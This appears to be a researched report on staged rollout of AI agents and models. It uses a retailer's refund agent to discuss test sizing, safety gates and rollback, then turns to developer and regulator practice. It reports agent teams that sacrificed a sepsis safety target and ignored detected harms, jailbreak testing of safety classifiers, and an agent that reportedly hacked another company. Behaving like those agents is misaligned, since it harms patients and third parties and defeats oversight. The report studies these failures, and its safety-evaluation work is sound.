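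*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine. In each team, a manager agent split a programming job into eight parts, one for each coder agent. The coders shared files but couldn't message one another. The researchers used five Claude models, one at a time, and typically ran each arrangement about 30 times per model.

In one task, agents had to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had a safety target of catching at least 95% of cases and a business target of spending no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 patients, which brought the average cost to at least $1,445 per patient. Because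 no program could meet both targets, the researchers measured which one the agents sacrificed.

Teams of agents sacrificed more safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams, a difference of 16 or 17 of the 28 patients. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but about five for Opus 4.1 and one for Sonnet 4.6.

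In a second job, the agents had to recommend news articles that would attract many readers without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. A retailer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from the model's capability, its record as a single agent, or a team's result on another task.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams tested the complete program less often, so they found fewer harmful results. When they did find one, they were more likely to ignore it, excuse it or leave it to another agent.

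In the sepsis task, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams across all the models. After the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it, the difference fell to four points. This supports their explanation but doesn't prove it. Another language model judged those behaviours from the transcripts and had access to each run's outcome. That may have influenced its judgements, even though it had to quote evidence. In the news task, the same behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap with only one of the five models.

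In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote a safety specification for the whole program before dividing the work, and appointed one coder as safety lead with authority to change any file. This brought teams back to about the level of single agents in the sepsis task. In the news task, teams came within a few points of single agents for every model except Opus 4.6, which remained eight points behind. Group chats and mutual review didn't work reliably, and neither did telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety.

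A further test used ten consulting assignments, some of them ethically dubious. With Opus 4.1, teams again did worse than single agents, but teams with an independent ethics lead did better than single agents. The gap between ordinary teams and single agents was smaller for most other models.

All the models came from one company, and the two programming tasks forced a choice between safety and business targets. Refund decisions may involve less conflict, so the gap could be smaller. The retailer should still treat a team of agents as a new candidate and test it from the prototype stage. It can assign one agent to check the whole case and give that agent the power to block any payment. The tests can include claims in which every step looks correct but the customer isn't entitled to the money.

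## Setting the criteria for moving between stages

So far, the retailer has moved its agent to the next stage whenever the results looked good enough. Before it sets proper criteria for these moves, it needs to know how much evidence is worth collecting.

### How large a test pays for itself

A larger test makes a wrong choice less likely, but it also gives more customers the worse option. *Test & Roll* (Feit and Berman, 2018) calculates the test size that best balances this trade-off when a company tries two options on *n* customers each, then gives everyone else the one that performed better.

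Let *N* be the total number of customers, *s* the standard deviation of results from one customer to the next, and *σ* the company's uncertainty about each option's average before the test. Unless the test is very small, the expected loss is roughly proportional to

2*n* + *N* × *s*² / (2*σ*²*n*)

The first term is the cost of the test itself, and the second is the cost of sometimes giving everyone else the wrong option. The sum is smallest when

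*n* = √*N* × *s* / (2*σ*)

so four times as many customers justify a test only twice as large. Feit and Berman's exact formula gives a slightly smaller size:

*n* = √((*N*/4)(*s*/*σ*)² + (¾(*s*/*σ*)²)²) − ¾(*s*/*σ*)²

"Test & Roll: Profit-Maximizing A/B Tests" recommends that a website expecting 100,000 visitors show each of two pages to 2,284 people. A standard significance test to detect a 2% improvement would need 18,468 people per page. With the smaller test, the site picks the worse page 10% of the time, compared with 3.6% for the larger one, but it gets more clicks overall (69,536 against 69,060). This is because most of the wrong choices are between pages that are almost equally good, and far more visitors are left to see the better page when the choice is right.

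The retailer can compare the average cost of a decision by the agent and by staff in the same way. Before the canary, the retailer's uncertainty about the difference was $2, which corresponds to a *σ* of about $1.41 for each option, and *s* was $10. The formula gives about 3,500 decisions per group if the retailer will use the winner for 100 days (a million requests), and about 7,000 if it will use the winner for 400 days.

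That calculation leaves out the $3 cost of checking whether each decision was right. Adding this to the cost of the test lowers the 100-day figure to about 1,600 per group, close to the 1,400 the retailer used. The retailer also knows its staff's record much better than the agent's. In such cases, Feit and Berman would give the newer option more than half of the test sample.

### The cost of switching and the cost of waiting

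Feit and Berman assume that switching is free, so it doesn't matter which of two equal options the company picks. Replacing a hundred staff with an agent is far from free. Digalakis, Pérignon and colleagues (2025), in *The Challenger*, separate the costs that an organisation pays before a decision, at the moment of switching and afterwards. Their case is a lender with an established credit model and a new one that improves as data accumulate. The value of switching, compared with dropping the new model, is

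decisions per day × days left × (gain per decision − running cost) − switching cost

Money already spent on testing doesn't appear, because it is gone whichever way the decision goes.

Suppose the agent's decisions are worth $0.60 more per request than the staff's, before subtracting $0.10 for computing, and that switching to the agent costs $500,000. At 10,000 requests a day, the retailer gains $5,000 a day, so the switch is profitable only if the agent stays in use for more than 100 days. If it stays in use for 300 days, the retailer gains $1 million after the cost of switching.

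The retailer can also wait to switch. If it is already running the agent in shadow mode on all requests, it pays for the computing either way, so one more day costs the full $0.60 on each of 10,000 decisions, or $6,000. The wait is worthwhile if the agent improves enough to raise the gain on every later decision by about a fifth of a cent. The switching cost doesn't affect this comparison, because it is the same on either day. In the basic model of Digalakis and colleagues, costs therefore determine whether to switch, while the timing depends on how fast the agent improves.

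Slow improvement justifies a longer wait, but it may also mean the new model isn't worth testing further, even if it would eventually overtake the old one. In one credit-scoring study, a rule that considered only current results sometimes dropped promising models too early because the first estimates were noisy. A rule that also projected the recent trend came closest to the best possible result.

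A frozen refund agent doesn't improve while the retailer watches it, so waiting makes sense only if developers are fixing its faults.

### The price of evidence on severe errors

These methods weigh average gains against average losses, so they are a poor guide to rare disasters. Feit and Berman warn that their main formula gives too small a test size for events that happen less than 5% of the time, and severe errors are far rarer than that.

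*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies the calculation behind the rule of three to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car is no worse, a developer would need 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. If the cars had the same death rate as human drivers, estimating that rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same hundred cars.

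Waymo's fleet had driven 271 million miles by June 2026, but it took years of commercial service to reach that total, so nobody could have collected that evidence before launch.

The retailer's problem is similar but smaller. Suppose it handles 100,000 requests a day and wants fewer than one severe error a day. To show that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, it would have to review about 300,000 decisions without finding a severe error. This would take ten reviewers 300 working days and cost $900,000. If they found one severe error, they would need to review about 474,000 decisions in total to establish the same bound, and the cost would rise to $1.4 million.

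One severe error a day costs $2,000, or $730,000 a year, so the proof would cost more than a year of the losses it rules out. The retailer could instead have staff check the 2,000 daily claims over $1,000 before payment. The checks would cost $6,000 a day and pay for themselves if they prevented at least three severe errors a day. The shadow run could not rule out a rate as high as 100 a day, so the checks are a sensible start. They also build a record of how the system handles the riskiest claims, and the retailer can reduce the checks if that record stays clean.

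Even 300,000 clean decisions may be weaker evidence than they seem. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) considers a nuclear safety system that an assessor is 70% confident has no faults. A long clean record could mean that the system is fault-free, or that the tests were so alike that they amounted to repeating one test. If the assessor can't rule out the second explanation, confidence rises as the system passes more tests but levels off below certainty.

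### Confidence bootstrapping

Mileage is the only information about the car in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. A developer who has already tested a car thoroughly has other grounds for confidence, which can reduce the mileage required. One analysis starts from 90% confidence that the cars are a hundred times safer than the target, and so requires 69 million miles without a death instead of 275 million. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list message by one of the researchers who took this approach, calls it more realistic because nobody would develop a vehicle without precautions that justify some confidence.

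Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, use the same idea to decide how fast a rollout may grow. The method has four steps:

1. Before operation begins, an assessor states the probability *P* that the system has no dangerous faults, based on how its developers built and tested it.
2. The system operates on a small scale without a mishap.
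3. The assessor calculates the lowest probability that a further period, *k* times as long as the record so far, will also pass without a mishap.
4. If that probability is high enough, the system operates for the further period. If no mishap occurs, the record is now longer, and the assessor repeats the third step.

Let *x* be the chance that a faulty system would have produced the clean record so far. Its chance of also getting through the further period is then *x*^(*k*+1). Allowing for both possibilities, the probability that the further period is clean is

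(*P* + (1 − *P*) *x*^(*k*+1)) / (*P* + (1 − *P*) *x*)

Nobody knows *x*, so the assessor uses the value that gives the lowest result. With *P* at 80% and *k* at 3, that value is about 0.61, and the result is 90%. The lowest result comes from an intermediate value because a much worse system would probably have failed already, and a much better one would probably survive the next period too.

Bishop and colleagues illustrate this case with test cars that each drive 10,000 km a month. One car drives for the first month. If it has no mishap, three cars may drive in the second month, with at most a 10% chance of a mishap. If they have none either, the record is four car-months, which would allow 12 more, but the example uses only nine cars in the third month. After 13 car-months without a mishap, the developer can have 90% confidence that another 39 will also be free of mishaps, which is 4.3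 months of driving with nine cars.

In the first month, the assessor has no record yet and can rely only on *P*, so the chance of a mishap could be as high as 20%.

The method can't justify confidence about a long future from a short record alone. To have 90% confidence in a future period as long as the record, an assessor needs an initial belief, *P*, of 67%. This rises to 80% for a period three times as long and 89% for one a hundred times as long, where almost all of the confidence comes from the initial belief. A growing fleet also uses up its permitted operation faster. If it adds vehicles at a steady rate, its total mileage rises with the square of time, so with *k* at 3, a clean year supports one more year of growth rather than three.

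With the same 80% belief that its agent will make no severe errors, the retailer could grow like this from its 1% canary:

| Fortnight | Requests the agent decides a day | Clean decisions by the end | Most decisions allowed next |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 1,400 | 4,200 |
| Second | 300 | 5,600 | 16,800 |
| Third | 1,200 | 22,400 | 67,200 |
| Fourth | 4,800 | 89,600 | 268,800 |

In the fifth two-week step, the agent could decide all 10,000 daily requests. But the retailer has to know that the earlier decisions were free of errors, and reviewing 89,600 of them costs about $269,000. Payment disputes also appear too late to inform a decision made every two weeks.

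The larger difficulty is justifying the 80% confidence. Bishop and colleagues wouldn't expect much confidence that a car for ordinary roads has no dangerous faults. In their example, the assessor is instead 80% confident that the accident rate is at most one per 100 million km, which is close enough to zero for a short test period. To use the same approximation for the 67,200 decisions of its fourth fortnight, the retailer would need to be 80% confident that severe errors occur in fewer than about one in seven million decisions. Its 2,000 old cases and 3,000 reviewed shadow decisions are far too few to justify that.

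The method suits simple safety software better. A check that blocks any refund larger than the order is short enough for developers to test thoroughly, and they could reasonably believe it has no faults.

### Koopman's objection

Self-driving safety expert Philip Koopman rejects this way of expanding a rollout. In a 2022 talk, *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance*, he argued that it exposes other road users to undue risk, even when the developer believes the system is probably perfect. Pedestrians who encounter the first cars bear a risk that nobody has yet shown to be acceptable. He raised the same objection to phased releases of updates. In his slides, *Test-centric safety assurance* (2022), he concludes that "safety testing" on public roads without a driver is unsafe and that bootstrapping won't fix this.

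Koopman proposes basing each expansion on a safety case instead of on miles driven. In *Quick Look At Redefining Safety* (2025), he defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific environment. For the refund agent, a clean record would be only one part of that evidence. The safety case might also list the ways the agent could cause a large loss and, for each, the control that prevents it and the test showing that the control works.

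But a safety case can be wrong. *New systems, inevitable doubt, actual risk* (Bishop et al., 2023) considers an argument that the risk of a mishap is at most one in a million per flight. If the argument has a 90% chance of being correct and nobody knows the risk if it isn't, the risk on the first flight could be as high as about 10%. After 100 flights without a mishap, the same worst-case reasoning puts the risk on the next flight at about 1 in 2,500. Starting small therefore limits the damage if the argument is mistaken.

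These figures also support Koopman's point, since the first passengers face by far the greatest uncertainty. Bishop and colleagues can calculate that risk, but their method can't be used to decide whether it is fair to impose it on people who haven't agreed to it.

In practice, the two positions overlap. Bootstrapping needs an initial belief, and a safety case is a good way to justify one. Koopman doesn't demand statistical proof before launch either. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, accept that developers will have to decide without it, but ask for a practicable amount of testing, sound engineering, a strong safety culture and strict monitoring after launch. Koopman won't accept a clean record in place of the safety argument, so his objection still applies if the retailer guesses its 80% rather than justifying it.

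*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) points out that a developer may have less confidence in the argument for a very strong claim. The retailer would struggle to argue that its agent never approves a false refund claim. It could argue much more convincingly that no automatic refund can exceed $50, because the payment system blocks anything larger.

The objection is also weaker when the organisation can repair the harm. If the retailer's agent wrongly refuses a refund, the retailer can apologise and pay the customer the next day, but a car company can't repair the harm when its car kills someone. This difference is a good reason to set stricter gates for actions that nobody can undo.

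### A gate for each kind of action

The retailer might set these gates for three of the agent's actions. It treats a large refund as irreversible because it may never get the money back.

| | Read-only: looking up orders | Reversible: refunds under $50, with a six-hour hold | Irreversible: refunds over $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 2,000 old requests without opening a stranger's file | 1,400 canary decisions with at most 19 ordinary errors and no severe ones, plus a successful rollback drill | 3,000 shadow decisions on large claims with no severe errors, plus a safety case |
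| Largest exposure | All 10,000 requests a day, but only the file of the customer who wrote | 1,000 requests a day | 20 claims a day |
| Review share | 0.5%, afterwards | 10%, before the hold ends | 100%, before payment |
| Stop condition | One file opened without a reason | One severe error, or a sampled refund still unchecked when the hold ends | One severe error that reviewers missed |
| Who decides | Manager of the agent team | Head of customer service | Finance director |

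The limit of 19 ordinary errors comes from the 2% error rate that the retailer will accept. An agent with a true rate of 2% would average 28 errors in 1,400 decisions and has about a 5% chance of making 19 or fewer. An agent with a true rate of 1% has a 92% chance of passing. To make the test stricter for bad agents without failing more good ones, the retailer would have to review more decisions.

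At 200 large claims a day, collecting 3,000 shadow decisions takes 15 days. Even if none of those decisions contains a severe error, the true rate of severe errors could still be 0.1%. At that rate, an agent limited to 20 claims a day would make one severe error every 50 days on average. If reviewers catch 80% of these errors, one would get through every 250 days.

The reviews in the table cost $510 a day, most of it spent on reviewing small refunds. The person who decides whether the system moves to the next stage should be accountable for the losses, which is why the developers' own manager approves only read-only access. A manager under pressure to launch might accept weaker evidence.

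### Pass marks and permissions

A single pass mark allows only full approval or rejection. *EnterpriseVal* (Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid, 2026) proposes two thresholds for each measure. The outer one is the minimum for any use, and the inner one is the level at which the system can expand without extra controls. The business owner, the model's owner and the risk department agree on both before seeing any results.

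The organisation judges each measure by the cautious end of its confidence interval. If every measure passes its inner threshold, the organisation can scale the system up. If any measure fails its outer threshold, the organisation rejects the system. In all other cases, it approves the system conditionally, with more review or a narrower scope, and sets a date for reaching the inner thresholds. A very good score on one measure can't make up for a failure on another.

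Suppose the retailer sets an outer threshold of 2% for ordinary errors and an inner one of 1.2%. If reviewers find 14 errors in 1,400 decisions, the measured rate is 1%, but the upper bound is about 1.6%, so the agent gets conditional approval. To bring the bound below 1.2% at the same measured rate, the retailer would have to review about 6,700 decisions, which would cost roughly $20,000.

Ali and colleagues tried their method at a global bank, where two AI models drafted sections of credit memos. One model found 80% of the policy points it had to check. Because the inner threshold was "more than 80%", it got only conditional approval on that measure. The bank hadn't recorded sample sizes or confidence intervals, and Ali and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is meaningless without them. But the exercise revealed that someone had written a pair of thresholds the wrong way round,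 and that another project planned to use a model to evaluate its own output.

An agent can pass every threshold and still have permissions that nobody has examined. Zhao and colleagues approach the gate from that side, with six questions to answer before an agent gets more authority. For the refund agent, they become:

- Which customer, order and dates does each of its statements refer to?
- Which tools can it call?
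- Which of those calls change something?
- How does it show that it is unsure, or decline to decide?
- How does the retailer confirm that a problem is fixed, and what triggers a rollback?
- Which stage of testing supports the authority it is asking for?

The second and third questions could reveal that the agent's login also allows it to close accounts, which an error rate for refunds would not show. But the questions set no pass mark, and a team could answer all six honestly about an agent that is wrong a third of the time. The retailer therefore needs both the questions and a limit on the error rate. Zhao and colleagues want the answers, where possible, in a form that software can check, because permissions change more often than prompts.

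*EnterpriseVal* also links the amount of testing to the stakes. It rates a system's autonomy from 0 to 4 and the consequences of a mistake from 1 to 4, then averages the two and rounds up. An assistant that only drafts replies might score 1 for autonomy and 2 for consequences, putting it at the second of four levels of testing. An agent that pays refunds by itself scores 4 on both. At the fourth level, the retailer would need tests by people trying to trick the agent, independent checks of the results and monitoring after launch.

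### When to move the agent back

After a stop condition pauses the agent, someone has to decide which stage it moves to next. Under confidence bootstrapping, a single mishap destroys all confidence, since a system without faults couldn't have caused it. Bishop and colleagues consider this reasonable for a self-driving car early in its life, because a serious accident in the first 100,000 km would be a very bad sign if the target is one per 100 million km.

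That rule is too strict for a system that everyone expects to fail occasionally. In a blog post, Koopman advises checking the whole fleet's record to see whether an incident is the rare event that the safety case allowed for or part of a trend. Suppose the retailer accepted a severe error rate of 1 in 10,000, and the agent has made 5,000 decisions. At that rate, the chance of seeing at least one severe error is 39%, so one would not be surprising. The chance of at least two is 9%, and the chance of at least three is 1.4%. The retailer might resume after one, restrict the agent to smaller refunds after two, and return it to shadow mode after three.

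The retailer should consider the cause of severe errors as well as their number. If other fraudsters could copy the trick behind the first severe error, the retailer should act without waiting for another.

Ordinary errors need a different rule because their weekly count varies by chance. With 100 random reviews a day, the retailer could demote the agent if reviewers find 21 or more errors in a week. An agent with an error rate of exactly 2%, the accepted rate, would reach that number in about 5% of weeks. To return, the agent would have to pass the original gate again, with at most 19 errors in 1,400 decisions. The gap between the two conditions keeps a borderline agent from moving back and forth every week.

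The retailer should also make it easier to move the agent back a stage than to move it forward. Anyone on duty can move it back, but only the person named in the gate can move it forward.

Some warning signs don't involve errors. Zhao and colleagues would return a system to shadow mode if the data available for monitoring it changes, because a fault could then go unrecorded. They also recommend tracking how often people overrule the system and how often it receives types of cases it isn't approved to handle.

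A repaired agent is a new candidate, so its count of clean decisions restarts at zero. Bishop and colleagues warn that repairs to machine-learning systems don't reliably reduce the failure rate and may only make it fluctuate.

### Which changes need new evidence

Passing a gate approves only the configuration that was tested. Lonkar lists the parts of a configuration, such as the model, prompt and tools, and *EnterpriseVal* adds human review. Ali and colleagues treat a change to any part as a reason to evaluate the system again. Including human review is unusual but sensible, because the same agent produces different results with ten careful reviewers than with five hurried ones.

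If every edit required the full sequence of stages, developers would put off useful fixes. The retailer can match the new tests to what the change could affect:

| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| A new language model, including a supplier's update | Everything, from the prototype stage |
| The agent's instructions or the returns policy | Old cases under both versions, then a canary |
| A new tool or wider permission | Previews of the new action, then a canary that includes its combinations with existing ones |
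| Fewer reviewers, or less time for each review | The share of planted mistakes that reviewers catch |
| A payment limit or blocking rule | The rule itself, with requests that it should block |
| New products or a new group of customers | A fresh sample of those cases |

Small changes can add up, so the retailer should also repeat the full test on a fixed date, even if no single edit seemed to require it.

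Evidence from before a change can still count if the developer can show that the change did not make the system less safe. Bishop and colleagues note that a clean record from the earlier version then gives a conservative estimate of the new version's safety. It is easier to show that safety has not fallen after tightening a payment limit than after switching to a new language model, which may do better on average but worse on one kind of claim.

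Frequent updates therefore limit how low an error rate the retailer can demonstrate. Suppose its supplier replaces the language model every 90 days, and ten reviewers together check 1,000 decisions a day. They can check 90,000 before the next update. If they find no severe errors, the upper bound on the severe error rate is 1 in 30,000. At 100,000 requests a day, that still allows more than three severe errors a day, and the retailer reaches this bound only on the last day before the model changes. For a tighter bound, it would have to keep each version longer or hire more reviewers. Otherwise, it needs to limit what the agent can pay so that the retailer can afford the errors it can't rule out.

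## How AI developers and regulators stage access

The retailer's agent runs on a supplier's language model, and the supplier also had to decide how to introduce that model. The retailer can put a price on each mistake because every case is a refund request. The developer of a general-purpose model can't, because its customers choose the tasks. One customer may use the model to write a birthday message, and another may use it to look for security flaws in a hospital's network.

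The developer controls who gets access and which of the model's abilities they can use. Starting with a random 1% of users, as in an ordinary canary release, is a poor way to learn about deliberate misuse. Suppose a model will have 100 million users, 20 of whom would use it for a serious cyberattack. A random 1% is a million people, but there is an 82% chance that it includes none of the 20. A developer may therefore release a model with dangerous abilities to vetted users first. This makes early harm less likely, but a good record among vetted users is even weaker evidence of what attackers would do.

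### From employees to everyone

A developer usually gives a new model to its own employees first. Selected outsiders then test it, some by trying to make it misbehave and others by using it in their work. A research preview opens it to a limited group of customers who accept that it is unfinished. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) describes one such preview from April 2026, in which Amazon's cloud business offered Anthropic's model in one US region to a list of approved organisations. General release opens a model to anyone who signs up.

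Employees' use of a model is already a live stage, because the company relies on the work. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff heavily used the unreleased Model 2 to write software, generate training data and automate other engineering. A fault in that work could end up in the next model or in the tools that monitor it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that catastrophic harm from a misbehaving model is more likely to come from internal use than from customers' use. The company therefore also reviews models before internal deployment. Testing can have real effects even earlier, as the break-ins described in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) showed.

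An outside check at public release may therefore come months late. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that assesses the abilities and risks of AI models, instead examined the risks from agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR (2026) considers periodic assessments of a whole company much more promising for this kind of risk than assessments of one model at its public release.

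Company rules don't always cover internal use. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin's complaint that one of Anthropic's two safety frameworks has no binding provisions on internal deployment. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the framework as necessary for flexibility.

Safeguards can also miss an entire group of users. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons did not run on its contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026, although its released models had them. Testing the filters on public traffic could not have revealed this, just as Cloudflare's staged releases could not catch a faulty file that bypassed the staging process.

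### Mythos Preview: access for defenders first

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They were to use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in open-source software before attackers had anything comparable.

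This step was based on evidence that the model could be dangerous. Within a few weeks, the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of video software code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. The model found nearly all of these flaws without human guidance, and developed many of the attacks that exploit them.

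Those results justified keeping the model from the public, but they couldn't show when a wider release would be safe. Before a wider release, Anthropic needed safeguards that would detect and block dangerous requests. It planned to introduce and improve them on a less dangerous Claude Opus model. This is a canary release for the safeguards rather than the model. It can show how often they block harmless work, but it is a weaker test of how well they resist attack, because attackers have less reason to spend weeks defeating safeguards on a weaker model.

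By June 2, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and the company was inviting about 150 more organisations. These early results showed that the model was useful to defenders, but they were much weaker evidence of how people outside the project would use it.

### Fable 5: one model with two sets of permissions

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the general public with the new safeguards. It released the same underlying model to the existing Glasswing partners as Claude Mythos 5, without the safeguards against cyberattacks.

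The safeguards are classifiers, separate AI systems that look for risky requests. They flag requests to Fable 5 that concern cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or that appear to be part of an attempt to copy the model's abilities into a competing one. Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answers these requests instead, and the user is notified. The retailer used the same method when it gave the agent small claims and left large ones with staff. But the retailer can read the size of a claim from the order, while a classifier has to infer the purpose of a request.

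To justify the release, Anthropic cited several tests of whether people could get past these safeguards, which users call jailbreaking:

- On a set of hacking tasks, the classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress. Nobody tried to evade them in this test.
- An outside partner sent harmful requests one at a time, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. Fable 5 complied with none of them.
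- Participants in a bug bounty, a programme that pays people for finding faults, spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a broad range of dangerous abilities.
- The UK's AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first test.

The last result deserves at least as much weight as the 1,000 hours without a universal jailbreak. If skilled attackers find universal jailbreaks at a steady rate, the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on that rate at one per 333 hours. At that upper bound, 1,000 people each trying for an hour a day would find about three a day. The calculation is crude because attempts in a difficult search aren't independent, but any successful jailbreak could spread quickly to other users. Anthropic acknowledged that it probably can't prevent every universal jailbreak. It aimed to make them slow and difficult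 enough to develop that it could catch them before they were widely used, and it began keeping all traffic on these models for 30 days to help detect attacks.

Anthropic tuned the safeguards to be cautious, so they also affected honest users. They sent most questions about biology and chemistry to the weaker model. Anthropic reported that fewer than 5% of sessions triggered a safeguard, but did not say how many of the flagged requests were harmless.

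Anthropic also staged access because it had limited computing capacity. It included Fable 5 in subscriptions until June 22 and planned to charge for it separately after that until it had enough capacity. Developers can therefore slow a rollout for reasons other than gathering evidence about harm.

### Eighteen days without access

The subscription plan lasted three days. Fortune (2026) reported that on June 12, the US Commerce Department used national security export controls to bar Anthropic from giving the models to any foreign national, including those it employed. Anthropic turned both models off for everyone.

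Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that the government had learned of a narrow jailbreak, which involved asking the model to read some software and fix its flaws. According to Anthropic, this revealed a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. The company argued that the same standard would stop every developer from releasing new models. This is Anthropic's account of an order against its own product, and the government has not published its evidence in comparable detail.

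The two sides negotiated for more than two weeks. Access also came back in stages. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page records that some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 with the government's approval, and the government lifted the controls on both models on June 30.

Anthropic kept the split between the two versions. In September, it made Fable 5.1 generally available and limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). In October, it introduced three levels of access for security professionals, so a customer can apply for the abilities its work requires.

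### OpenAI's Operator

When OpenAI released Operator, an agent that uses websites on a person's behalf to do things like shop and send email, it faced the risk that the agent could harm users even when their requests were reasonable. The main concern with Mythos was what users might ask it to do.

OpenAI introduced Operator in January 2025 as a research preview for US subscribers to its most expensive consumer plan. The *Operator System Card* (2025) reports that an early version made 13 errors on 100 typical tasks. Five were hard to reverse or potentially severe, such as emailing the wrong person or setting the wrong date for a medication reminder. OpenAI then made the agent ask for confirmation before important actions, and estimated that this cut the risk by about 90%. That estimate is rough because it is based on only five such errors. Confirmation also works only if users refuse the bad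 actions, which few testers did in Anthropic's Claude Code experiment.

In July 2025, OpenAI built the same abilities into ChatGPT and offered them to more subscribers. Charging a high price limits the number of users without screening them, so it suits a preview of a product whose mistakes mostly affect the person using it. Anthropic chose which organisations could use Mythos because misuse was likely to harm people other than the users.

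OpenAI also delayed a model release for a safety review in August 2026 and said it would slow development while it overhauled its research systems, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). An agent it was testing had hacked another AI company the month before.

### Why METR agreed that the risk was low

In its August report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models (those that act on aims their developers didn't intend) from "very low" to "low". METR staff members Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the risk was probably low as of July, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

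The reviewers called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication but removed nothing from it.

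The reason for the agreement matters more than the rating. A catastrophe of this kind requires a model to attempt something harmful, to be able to succeed, and to get past the safeguards:

expected catastrophes = tasks × chance of an attempt × chance the model could succeed × chance the safeguards fail

Suppose a model performs ten million tasks and attempts something catastrophic in one of every 100,000, which makes 100 attempts. It is capable of succeeding in only one in 1,000 attempts, and the safeguards miss 10% of them. The expected number of catastrophes is 0.01, so it is almost certain that none will occur. Even without safeguards, there would be about a 90% chance of no catastrophe. Now suppose a stronger model makes the same number of attempts under the same safeguards, but is capable of succeeding in half of them. The expected number of catastrophes is five.

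The first model's clean record is therefore very weak evidence that the second is safe. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues counted a car's winter record towards summer only because the assessor had grounds to believe that summer was no harder. A developer has grounds to expect harder conditions with a more capable model. The useful part of the old record is the 100 attempts and how many of them the safeguards caught, so developers should count attempts as well as harm.

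Anthropic uses experience with earlier models as one of several arguments that hidden misalignment is unlikely in the new ones. It lists as a limitation that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. A year earlier, METR (2025) similarly judged that Claude Opus 4 posed little risk of sabotage, partly because the model's abilities were limited and partly because of experience with previous models. An argument from limited ability has to be made again for each stronger model, and at some point it will fail.

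AI research may be getting closer to the point where self-improving AI becomes a concern. Anthropic expects this to happen once the pace of progress has doubled compared with research done without AI, and judged in August that it had not yet doubled. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

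### California, the UK and Singapore

In all these cases except the June order, the developer decided when to move to the next stage. Governments have tried several ways to give outsiders a part in that decision.

| | California's permits for driverless vehicles | UK Financial Conduct Authority's AI Live Testing | Singapore's framework for agentic AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry condition | A permit for each stage, test mileage and a safety case | A developed proof of concept, a role in UK financial markets, and selection by the regulator | None |
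| Data reported | Crashes and a wide range of operating data | Information the firm shares during the test | None required |
| Who can halt operation | The regulator, by suspending the permit | The firm, or the regulator under its ordinary powers | The organisation using the agent |
| Binding | Yes | No, though financial law still applies | No |
| Latest status | New rules adopted in April 2026 | Second group due to finish by the end of 2026 | Published in January 2026 |

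California's scheme is the most like a staged software rollout. A company needs separate permits to test with a safety driver, to test without one, and to deploy. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced new rules on April 28 that also allow driverless heavy trucks in the state. Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles adopted autonomous vehicle regulations* confirms that the new rules keep testing with a driver as the first step.

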